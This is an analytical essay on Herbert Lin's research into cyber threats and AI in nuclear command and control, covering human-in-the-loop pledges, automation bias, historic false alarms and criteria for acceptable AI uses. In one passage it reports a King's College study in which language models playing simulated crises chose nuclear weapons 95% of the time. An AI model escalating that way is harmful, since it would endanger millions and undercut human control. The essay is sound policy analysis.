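# Herbert Lin on AI, Cyber Risk and the Control of Nuclear Weapons

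## Lin's work at Stanford and the cyber risks to nuclear weapons

Herbert Lin is a scholar at Stanford University who studies how computers, hacking and artificial intelligence (AI) change the risk of nuclear war. He has a doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 1986 to 1990 he worked on defense policy and arms control for the US House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the military. He then directed studies of technology and public policy at the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, until 2014, according to his CISAC profile page, *Herbert Lin*.

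Since 2014, Lin has held posts at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and its Hoover Institution, a policy research center, according to CISAC's announcement of his talk *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*. In June 2025 he was also director of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which explains new technologies to policymakers, according to the author's note to his article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). His CISAC profile, which lists work as late as March 2026, does not mention that job. His interests extend beyond nuclear weapons. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a May 2026 Hoover essay by Langan Riekhof and Lin, defines such a surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly breaks the assumptions behind a country's plans and forces a major response. They suspect that unplanned uses of a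 technology will catch governments off guard more badly than its invention will.

### The nuclear enterprise and its chain of command

A country's nuclear enterprise consists of its explosive devices, the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, the submarines, air bases and silos that support those vehicles, and the command system that connects them. Every part uses computers. For example, the United States no longer tests its warheads by exploding them, so scientists rely heavily on computer simulations to judge whether an aging warhead would still work. Someone who secretly altered the simulation code could convince them that a defective warhead works.

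Lin distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the people, procedures and policies through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons, and NC3 is the technology that NC2 runs on. For example, an officer who checks that an order is genuine is part of NC2, while the radio link that carried the order is part of NC3. In the lecture slides *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) divides NC2 into five jobs: keeping continuous control of the weapons, monitoring events and threats, drawing up plans, deciding whether to use or move weapons, and carrying out those decisions.

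A leader who decides to use nuclear weapons issues an order, which people in a chain of command authenticate and pass down to the crews at the launchers. No known arrangement lets a leader fire a missile directly by pushing a button. The chain must always deliver a valid order and never allow a launch without one, which specialists call the always/never dilemma. Anna Miskelley, a graduate student who reviewed Lin's book in American University's *Book Review*, explains that these goals conflict because a weapon that is always ready is easier to fire by mistake, while one with many safeguards is more likely to be out of action when a real order comes. In 2010 launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Lin cites the accident as a sign of what a hacker might be able to do.

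A further danger, which the chain of command cannot catch, is that the president gives a genuine order because of a mistaken belief. In his December 2021 slides, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2021) described how the United States could escalate after misreading a hack meant for some nonnuclear purpose, or after falling for a provocation that terrorists had staged to look like another country's work. Every officer could authenticate the resulting order correctly and the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

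### Why replacing old systems adds risk

Lin made his main case in the book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) and condensed it in a companion article, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). He begins by acknowledging that the old NC3 system is fairly hard to hack. Senior officers called the cyber threat to it "fairly minimal." Lin attributes this resistance more to the system's wiring than to the age of its parts. Dedicated lines run from point to point, few of them connect to outside networks, and engineers have fitted even the newer components into the same layout.

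General John Hyten, then in charge of US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, gave one reason for replacing the nuclear command and control system in March 2019, when he said it was reliable but that its functionality would be questionable in about a decade. The last big overhaul dates from the mid-1980s, when the threat of attack on satellites was much lower. Planners also want a system that would survive a limited nuclear strike and let a president direct further operations through damaged links. Nobody has ever tested the existing system from end to end in a real nuclear environment.

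The replacement will do more than the old system, and Lin's next premise is that added functions give attackers more ways in. Users ask for speed, more options and links to other systems. Each request adds code and interfaces, which can hide flaws and make the system harder to check. Lin accepts that better programming tools can let engineers add functions without adding complexity for a time, but he thinks the tools would have to keep improving without pause for this to last. Meanwhile, the military is giving up the isolation that protected the old system. Admiral Cecil Haney, Hyten's predecessor, told the Senate in 2014 that the command was moving from hardwired links to a network built on internet protocols.

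Lin's best evidence for this premise is a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on tests of US weapons systems then under development. In one test, the attackers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control. Another team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to keep going. Program officials said their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The report covered weapons in general, so it shows how the Pentagon buys and defends software but does not prove that any particular nuclear link is open to attack. The report is still relevant because the armed services also buy most of the nuclear hardware.

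The last premise concerns entanglement, the specialists' term for the use of the same systems by nuclear and conventional forces. Sharing saves money and helps in a conventional war, because a satellite that detects the launch of an intercontinental missile can also detect a short-range one. But an enemy fighting a conventional war has a sound military reason to attack that satellite, and the side that loses it sees an attack on its nuclear warning system. Hacking adds to the confusion because spies and saboteurs use the same techniques to break into a network, and the victim cannot tell which it has found until the intruder's code runs. Hyten said in February 2020 that NC3 would operate partly within Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to join the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network, so Lin was describing official policy.

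### An adversary announces that it has planted malware

One of Lin's scenarios shows how a hack could do harm without disabling any weapons. Before any crisis, country A tampers with suppliers to get malware or faulty hardware into some of country B's missiles, submarines or bombers. In a later confrontation, A tells B what it has done and gives B enough clues to find a few of the compromised platforms. After B finds them, A says it has done the same to many others.

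B can find malware but cannot prove that none is left. Lin asks what B should do but does not answer, and the options look poor. Inspecting everything would take weapons out of service during a crisis. Ignoring the claim would mean betting that enough of the force still works. Believing it could push B to raise its alert level, give field commanders launch authority, or strike first. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the war-gaming program at Hoover, considers all three reactions plausible for a state that has stopped trusting its ability to retaliate (Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*).

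The obvious objection is that announcing a hack lets the victim patch the flaw it uses. Gartzke and Lindsay (2017) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this is why states can advertise their missiles but have to hide their cyber capabilities. Lin's scenario partly avoids this problem because A reveals only a sample of its malware. But B can then search its whole force for the same flaw, so the remaining malware would have to exploit different ones, and Schneider notes that separate exploits for separate platforms take a great deal of time and money. Unfortunately, A may not need them, because once the sample proves real, a bluff about the rest could work nearly as well.

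War games suggest that A may be the more worrying party. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about technology makes people strike early or hold back, and whether certainty makes them attack the other side's nuclear forces. Schneider concludes from this work that overconfidence in a cyber exploit is especially dangerous when the exploit threatens the enemy's means of retaliation. This fits another of Lin's scenarios, in which A has secretly penetrated B's forces and sees no reason to back down, while B, unaware of the penetration, sees no reason to back down either. By that logic, A's announcement might even calm the situation, provided B believes it and does not panic.

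### An AI attacks satellites in a conventional war

Lin's other example, from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, does not involve hacking. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one gives an AI the authority to attack satellites that supply tracking and targeting data for the enemy's conventional weapons. The AI has no connection to nuclear forces and works as intended, but some of the satellites it destroys also support the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy does not know why it has lost them, but it knows that its nuclear forces now have less support and that a country planning a nuclear first strike would want to weaken them in this way.

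In this scenario, a promise by both governments to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear launches would not help, even if they kept it throughout. Lin observes that no comparable political commitment covers attacks on satellites. In February 2008, a US warship fired an SM-3, an interceptor built for missile defense, at a satellite. The missile needed no modification beyond new software and some added instruments. The ship's Aegis combat system is already highly automated, and its manufacturer is adding AI to it. Lin imagines a Chinese early-warning satellite detecting an SM-3 launch that an AI had directed, and China taking it for the start of an attack on its satellites. The crisis could then get worse even if no satellite were hit.

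The danger in this example comes mostly from entanglement, since a human commander could pick the same target and cause the same alarm. But using AI removes an opportunity for someone to ask what else a satellite is used for. A government could restore that opportunity by requiring human approval for such targets, or by keeping a list of satellites the AI must not attack, but only if it knows which enemy satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions.

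### What Lin recommends, and how reviewers took it

Most of Lin's recommendations would require the military to give something up. In his 2021 article, he wants designers to identify the minimum functions that nuclear operations require, build a simple system that performs them, and add to it sparingly. Bomber crews might lose the ability to report battle damage or receive new targets in flight. The system would keep the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery, even though they add complexity. The minimal system could also serve as an independent backup. Lin would let Strategic Command allocate money for NC3, because the services now control the budgets and care most about conventional fighting. He also wants operators to act as if an enemy were already inside their networks and to keep enough skill to do essential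 jobs by hand, such as planning the midair refueling of bombers.

He also wants the old and new systems to run side by side for years, with staff checking the output of one against the other. Decades of faults have been found and fixed in the old system, and no new one can match that record on its first day. Running both is expensive, and the time for it is limited, a problem Lin does not dwell on. If Hyten's estimate was right, the old system becomes doubtful around 2029, so every delay in the new one leaves less time to compare them.

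The most contested proposal is to end launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any enemy warhead has exploded. Lin concedes that this would weaken deterrence somewhat, but he thinks the extra time to look for a fault or a hack is worth it. He adds that getting rid of silo-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy on the ground, would remove much of the pressure to fire early. Miskelley praises his account of the trade-offs but reports that critics consider the matter more complicated than he conveys, because accidental launch is very unlikely and 32 US nuclear weapons accidents have produced neither an accidental detonation nor a war. That record is reassuring about chance mishaps, but much less so about an opponent who is trying to cause a false alarm. Miskelley also argues that good security keeps a system usable under attack, which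 seems right, and Lin could use this argument with the officers he hopes to persuade.

Other reviewers praised the book. The publisher's page quotes J. A. Stever in *CHOICE* ("Highly recommended") and Melissa Griffith in *Survival*, who found it informative for novices and experts alike. Because the publisher chose these quotations, they are weak evidence for the book's argument.

### Schneider's test

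Schneider's article is a better one, though not hostile to Lin, whom she thanks for helping to get it published. She complains that writers on this subject guess at what hackers can do and how leaders would respond, and overlook the structure of the networks. She borrows from percolation theory, which studies how many nodes a network can lose before it falls apart. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them can survive losing a lot of nodes, while one that depends on a few large hubs may fail after losing a handful.

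She then asks which kind of nuclear use each shape encourages. Deliberate use is part of a strategy. Inadvertent use results from a conventional war that nobody meant to turn nuclear. Accidental use happens when no state has chosen it, for example after a misunderstood order.

| Network | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
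| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

This is a problem for Lin, who advises the military to simplify its nuclear systems and separate them from conventional ones. If simplifying leaves a few hubs and few paths, Schneider's scheme puts the result in the cell where deliberate use is most likely, because an attacker can be confident of what it is hitting and how much damage will follow. A messier network would leave the attacker less sure. Lin's independent backup is much less open to this criticism than his general plea for simplicity, since a backup adds a path. Lin and Schneider also agree about the cost. Her safest option, redundant nodes, is the most expensive, and her cheaper one is to harden the hubs and hope that the defenders win.

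Her scheme is a set of hypotheses that she does not test on measurements of any real NC3 network. Actual cyber operations have led to less escalation than either author's scenarios describe. In *Introduction*, which opens the collection containing Schneider's article, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, and that new technologies in the Ukraine war have not so far led to nuclear escalation. They add that good cyber defense and even spying can steady a crisis by protecting a leader's messages or showing what the other side intends. However, neither Iran nor Venezuela has nuclear weapons, so those two operations are not evidence of how a nuclear power would react to finding an intruder in its own command system.

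Public information about NC3 modernization supports Lin's premise about sharing more clearly than his premise about complexity. The program was under way by June 2024, when Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, quoted the head of the US Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. Schneider makes the same argument for many small nodes. In 2021 Lin stressed how disconnected the old system was, but by November 2025 he was stressing that NC3 has never been completely isolated and that it includes commercial satellites. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether designers have given up any functions for the sake of security. Testing will not fully settle the question either, since according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence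 and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

Schneider finds the same mixture in American intelligence networks. They now have more sensors, so losing one matters less, but the data flow into a small number of large processing centers that serve both nuclear and conventional users and increasingly rely on machine learning. She thinks physically sabotaging these centers would be difficult and the effects would probably be brief. She worries more about someone altering the data inside them, which she believes could make accidental nuclear use very likely. This is in tension with her remark that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. Her answer seems to be that the danger peaks when forces are already on alert and field commanders have authority to fire. Operators who discover even a small manipulation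 may distrust everything the center sends them, while false data that they miss will reach the president.

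## What human control of a nuclear decision requires

Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision does little good if that person is looking at false data. Lin addresses this problem in the first of the five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, that humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. He calls the popular picture of a government giving its launch codes to ChatGPT a misleading caricature, because nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. At the other extreme, nobody objects when people writing reports about nuclear weapons use word processors that suggest how to finish a word, though that is also AI.

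The hard cases lie in between. An AI could combine readings from many sensors to judge whether an attack is coming, or suggest courses of action to commanders before and during a war. A person would still make the final decision, but some of what that person believes would come from the AI.

### What governments have promised

Lin collects nuclear powers' statements on human control. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain promised that year to keep "human political control" of its weapons however it used AI. France joined both countries in a paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which used wording close to that of the American promise. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi stressed that humans, not AI, should control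 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The defense writer Peter W. Singer writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that Section 1638 of the U.S. defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In March 2025, two months into the Trump administration, the head of U.S. Strategic Command told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had reached an understanding in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. His quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons.

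| Statement | Where a human must have control or take part | Does the wording mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Britain, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Yes |
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | No |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
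| United States and China, 2026, as Bessent described it | Major military operations of any kind | Yes |

The important difference is the word "informing," which makes the American and French wording cover the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. The British and US-Chinese wording does not clearly do this. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in an article for the Arms Control Association that the State Department put almost the same sentence as the American and French one into its draft of a political declaration on military AI for a wider group of countries. The published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

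Bessent's version is broader than the others in that it would probably cover Lin's example of an AI that attacks satellites in a conventional war, since an attack on another power's satellites would count as a major military operation. But "involved" could mean almost anything, and as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The United States still says that humans must decide, but its newest statement is vaguer than its earlier ones.

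### A leader with nothing else to judge by

Lin uses an example to test promises to keep a human in the loop or in political control. Satellites and radars feed data into an AI-enabled command system that has no people in it. The system concludes from the data that an attack is under way and gives the national leader a recommendation with high confidence, and the leader then decides. Lin says this arrangement technically satisfies such a promise, although the leader has no information except what the system has supplied.

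Lin is right about the British wording and the US-Chinese wording of 2024. He seems too hard on the American and French wording, which covers actions "informing" a decision, because no human takes part in those actions in his example. A government could reply that processing sensor data is not "critical," but that would be hard to defend when the leader has no other information. The example is a good reason to keep the word "informing" in any future agreement.

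Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a computer, makes the leader's position worse. Shanahan expects it to be especially dangerous in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. To resist it, a leader would need some reason for doubt, and the automated chain does not provide one. No one knows how strong the effect would be in a head of government. Lin cites a consulting firm's web page and a *Forbes* article for it, not experiments on people who command nuclear forces. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that operators may instead distrust a system completely and hesitate when they need to act fast.

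*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a case from conventional war. In the US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi uses the case to show the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. People also skip checks for reasons other than automation bias, such as haste, so the case is better evidence of the harm a skipped check can cause than of automation bias.

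Singer thinks people who fear AI's role in nuclear launch ignore how politicians behave. He argues that leaders are confident in their own judgment, so they would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against their own view. Democratic leaders would also face public outrage, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time." Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

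This is a strong argument against the caricature, which Lin also rejects, but it does not address his example. The leader in the automated chain is forming a judgment from material supplied entirely by the machine, not overruling one they already hold. Self-confidence would not help much with two problems that Singer himself raises. He says that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under ten.

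Militaries use AI in many systems outside nuclear command, such as software that interprets images and language models that help analyze missions. Shanahan worries that the output could reach the assessments a president reads, and that the president may not know it. Two advisers could then seem to confirm each other when both had relied on the same model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least let a leader ask for evidence that had not passed through the model.

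### Lin's premises about machine learning

Lin distrusts the machine's recommendation partly because machine learning is opaque. During training, a computer adjusts a vast number of internal values called parameters, and a person who inspects them generally cannot work out the rules they represent. Researchers can now work out more than they could when he wrote. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Engineers using tools built on such findings might discover before a crisis that a warning system was reacting to the wrong feature of a radar track. But knowing what single neurons do is far from knowing why a large network reached a particular conclusion. Even a perfectly transparent system would report an attack if someone fed it false radar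 data showing one.

He also holds that machine learning is fundamentally statistical, so without other techniques it can find correlations but cannot explain causes. This limitation does not matter for many tasks. According to Agahi, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Such software can learn from real missile tests, but Singer points out that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war.

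Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a warning system is very accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years the system would give about a hundred false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis an attack is more likely, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a leader therefore needs to know how accurate the system is and also estimate how likely the other side is to attack.

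Lin's next premise is that a system with bad data will produce bad output. He adds that people can recognize it as bad only if they have some ground truth, an independently known correct answer, to compare it with. Finally, he argues that AI reorganizes what people already know rather than producing facts from nothing, and that it is no better than people at dealing with unknown unknowns.

The mathematics of 2026 makes this last premise look too strong. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Until then, nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. If that counts as reorganizing existing knowledge, so does most human mathematics. But a proof follows from axioms, and nobody can deduce from axioms whether a missile has left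 its silo. OpenAI could also put its proof into Lean, a program that checks every step. A leader with minutes to decide has no comparable check and will know for certain only when the warheads arrive or fail to. Better reasoning might reveal a contradiction in the sensor data, but it cannot replace a missing observation. Lin needs only this narrower claim for his argument about warning systems.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

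In November 1979 the US nuclear command system gave a false alarm after someone loaded a training tape into a working computer. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. A realistic training tape by definition supplies all the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look outside the sensor data would realize that the warning was false.

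The argument also applies to people. An officer who saw only what the tape produced would see an attack. In 1979, officials checked the faulty computer's output against satellite data and decided within minutes not to act because the satellites had not confirmed an attack. An AI with its own link to the satellites could have made the same comparison, perhaps sooner. Lin's conclusion therefore holds for an AI that gets all its data from systems fed by the tape, but not for every AI that combines sensor data.

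Agahi describes other ways AI could catch false alarms. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. These checks would help catch equipment faults, which have caused several false alarms. They would do little against a good training tape or false data planted by an enemy, because both are designed to look real.

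Lin has also cited the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during a false alarm in 1983. He told *WIRED* in 2025 that someone in Petrov's place has to go beyond the data a system has learned from, which an AI cannot do. Petrov's screen showed five missiles heading for the Soviet Union, according to the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018). Technicians told him over an intercom that they could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. He also could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a false alarm.

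Petrov's reasoning supports Lin less than it first seems to. A machine with access to the radars could also have noticed the missing tracks. Petrov's doubt that an attack would begin with only five missiles came from general knowledge of strategy. A program trained only on satellite images would lack that knowledge, but a current language model has learned from a great deal of writing about nuclear war and could easily raise the same objection. The objection could also have been wrong, since an enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks might begin with a small one.

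In both alarms, people had a second source of information and were free to believe it over the computer. Without that source and that freedom, a human would be no safer than a machine with the same data. A machine that had both would be safer than Lin allows, but someone would have to decide in advance which sources to connect, and nobody had planned for the tape that caused the 1979 alarm.

### Wisdom, mercy and fear

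Lin also wants people to decide because he thinks wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in a decision about nuclear weapons. In his view, people who feel no real fear of nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make it. He is unsure whether computers could ever truly have such traits, but he sees little progress toward that.

A study at King's College London seems to support him. Singer reports that language models playing out international crises in the study turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. But nobody could die in the simulation, so the result may reflect how the models play games more than how they would advise a president. Fear also doesn't reliably lead to restraint, since a frightened leader might refuse to launch or might launch early to avoid losing the weapons on the ground.

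Still, Lin's appeal to mercy and dread should hold up longer than arguments about intelligence. Shanahan lists deductive reasoning, common sense and moral judgment among the human qualities that machines cannot replicate, but the machine proofs of 2026 have already made the claim about deduction outdated. Lin's appeal would stand even if machines reasoned better than people about everything else, because it concerns what sort of being should decide whether to kill millions.

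### Does the loop include early warning?

Lin points out that nobody has settled how much "the loop" contains. It clearly includes the decision to launch, but it may or may not include the assessment of early-warning data or recommendations about targets. The 2022 American wording suggests it includes at least some early warning, but the government has not defined which actions are "critical" to informing the president.

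In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. A year later, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described the integration as under way, without the safeguards to manage it. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the data from existing warning systems. If officials treat each new tool as support outside the decision loop, they could build Lin's automated chain one piece at a time without thinking they had broken a promise of human control.

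Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment." He admits that they have no firm definitions, but thinks they at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do. But any government can call its own arrangements meaningful. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes the nuclear powers for not holding sustained discussions on how each plans to apply the human-in-the-loop principle. They may soon have an opportunity, since the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed on November 19, 2026, to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026).

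### A limit on risk instead of a rule about humans

Saltini and Pan would rather limit the risk of an accidental nuclear launch than define the human's role. They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power, where officials can set a required safety result and let engineers decide how to achieve it. The US regulator gives the example of a skydiver, for whom such a rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but not specify a ripcord or an automatic device. By 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million per year.

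To estimate that risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which traces each way a fault could spread. Suppose an AI reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in a hundred, human operators then miss it one time in a hundred, and a leader who receives the false report acts on it one time in a hundred. Multiplying these invented figures gives one accidental launch in ten million years, which is the proposed limit. Now suppose that automation bias makes the operators miss half of the errors that get past the backups. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one accidental launch in 200,000 years, even though the number of humans in the loop hasn't changed.

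The method quantifies how much protection the human provides, which Lin describes only in words. But the numbers for human behavior are the hardest to get. Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques have trouble with human and organizational factors, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They argue that even a failed attempt would be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That does not quite follow. If nobody can measure how often a human check would fail, nobody knows how much protection it provides, and it might provide a great deal.

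## Which uses of AI Lin would accept, and whether states can agree on limits

Saltini and Pan's method needs probabilities that perhaps nobody can supply. Lin offers policymakers a simpler approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He lists six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky.

Lin finds a use of AI more acceptable when the stakes are low, so mistakes do little harm, and when companies are pursuing the same use or a similar one, so the military can learn from their experience. He also favors uses where people can check the output against a clear ground truth and have time to review it, as they do when software helps them pick targets before a war but not when it picks them during one. It also helps if the rest of the system can still do its job when the AI fails, and if people can detect the worst failures and fix them without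 relying on the AI. For example, Lin notes that an AI that launches missiles, which he does not propose, would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile after an accidental launch.

Lin discusses several uses but never assesses any of them against all six conditions. In the table, "(Lin)" marks his own judgments, and the other entries apply his conditions to cases he left open.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Personnel screening | Early-warning analysis | Advice on courses of action |
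|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes (Lin) | No | No | No (Lin) |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Time for human review | Yes | Yes | Minutes at most | Yes before a crisis |
| Clear ground truth | Yes | Partly | Partly | No (Lin) |
| Separable from the rest | Yes | Yes | If analysts still see the raw data | Yes |
| Remedy if it fails | Yes | Partly | Until someone acts on it | Until someone acts on it |
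| Overall | Good candidate (Lin) | Good candidate (Lin) | Possibly helpful, risky as the only judge (Lin) | Less suitable (Lin) |

Predictive maintenance, which means replacing parts shortly before they fail, has a ground truth because mechanics can inspect the parts they remove. Screening has a weaker one because nobody learns what a person would have done if they had kept their job. Lin's "yes" on the stakes of maintenance seems right for ordinary errors, which he expects to cause minor inconvenience, but too generous if his 2021 warnings about hacking are correct. Someone who altered the maintenance data could leave bad parts in many missiles at once while every record showed them as sound.

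### Does counting the conditions work?

Lin calls the conditions incommensurate, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. He then tells policymakers that a use is more likely to make sense the more of the conditions it meets. But counting the conditions puts them on a common scale and gives each the same weight, even though low stakes surely matter more than having a commercial counterpart.

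Counting conditions works when one use meets every condition that another meets and at least one more, because the weights then make no difference. Predictive maintenance ranks above the other three uses in this way. A government cannot tell by counting whether early-warning analysis or advice on courses of action is riskier, because each has a different advantage. Warning software has a better ground truth, since its developers can test it on real missile launches, while planners can ask for advice months ahead and take their time over it.

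The conditions also depend on one another. Time for review helps little if the reviewer has nothing to check the output against. For high-stakes uses, a government would do better to require ground truth and a remedy than to let other conditions make up for their absence.

### How military AI has performed

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes a failed test that shows why ground truth matters. Developers had trained an experimental algorithm to find surface-to-surface missiles, using data from one sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. The testers could tell which answers were wrong because they knew where the missiles were.

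The news report that Lin cites dates from December 2021, and current systems may recognize missiles far better. But an algorithm that computes its confidence from learned patterns can still assign high confidence to cases that those patterns don't fit. This matters for nuclear warning because the test launches that warning software is trained on usually involve one missile or a few, while an attack meant to disarm a country could involve hundreds.

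Lin also reports successes, such as PANDA, a US Air Force system that monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which components will fail. This use fits his conditions well, although his source is a blog run by Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services to governments.

Lin's other main example of success is FORGE, a program in the much more sensitive area of missile warning. It uses machine learning to process data from the infrared satellites that watch for launches. Lin writes that it dramatically increases their sensitivity, so that they detect missiles earlier and track them for longer. He relies on an October 2025 announcement by SciTec, the contractor that built the system. He gives no false-alarm rate, which is an important omission because a more sensitive detector can also react to more things that are not missiles. A month before the announcement,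 Shanahan saw no sign of plans to put AI directly into NC3. Whether FORGE contradicts him depends on whether missile-warning satellites count as part of NC3.

Lin's reliance on a contractor is odd because the same article explains why people who promote military technology sound too hopeful. Program managers compete for money and have little reason to be candid about problems. People in the military's "can-do" culture treat doubt as defeatism. People also need less evidence to accept good news than bad news. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that officials had called revolutionary, then canceled it in 2021.

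Lin proposes assessing new technology realistically, with independent reviews and spending that rises only as a program shows results. He also proposes letting local units experiment with cheap equipment that is good enough to use at once. The first remedy would suit nuclear systems well, but the second would be a poor fit for anything involved in a launch order, where "good enough" is not safe enough. Units could still try it on maintenance or paperwork.

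### Using language models to predict an enemy

Lin considers it inherently risky to have AI judge intent, because such judgments are subjective. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, supports a very similar use. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use, but he thinks US military planners should use language models to study how an enemy might react to an American attack.

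Peters gives the example of a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island, using made-up numbers to show what a model's output would look like. Given data on each side's forces and profiles of Chinese leaders, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

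Nobody could check the 10% figure. Testing whether a forecaster's 10% predictions come true a tenth of the time requires many similar cases, and no country has ever bombed a Chinese base in a war between nuclear powers. Peters argues that if models predict enemy reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That is reasonable, but nobody can establish that models do predict better. Human analysts have no real cases to check their predictions against either, and a precise percentage may make it easier to forget that these cases are missing.

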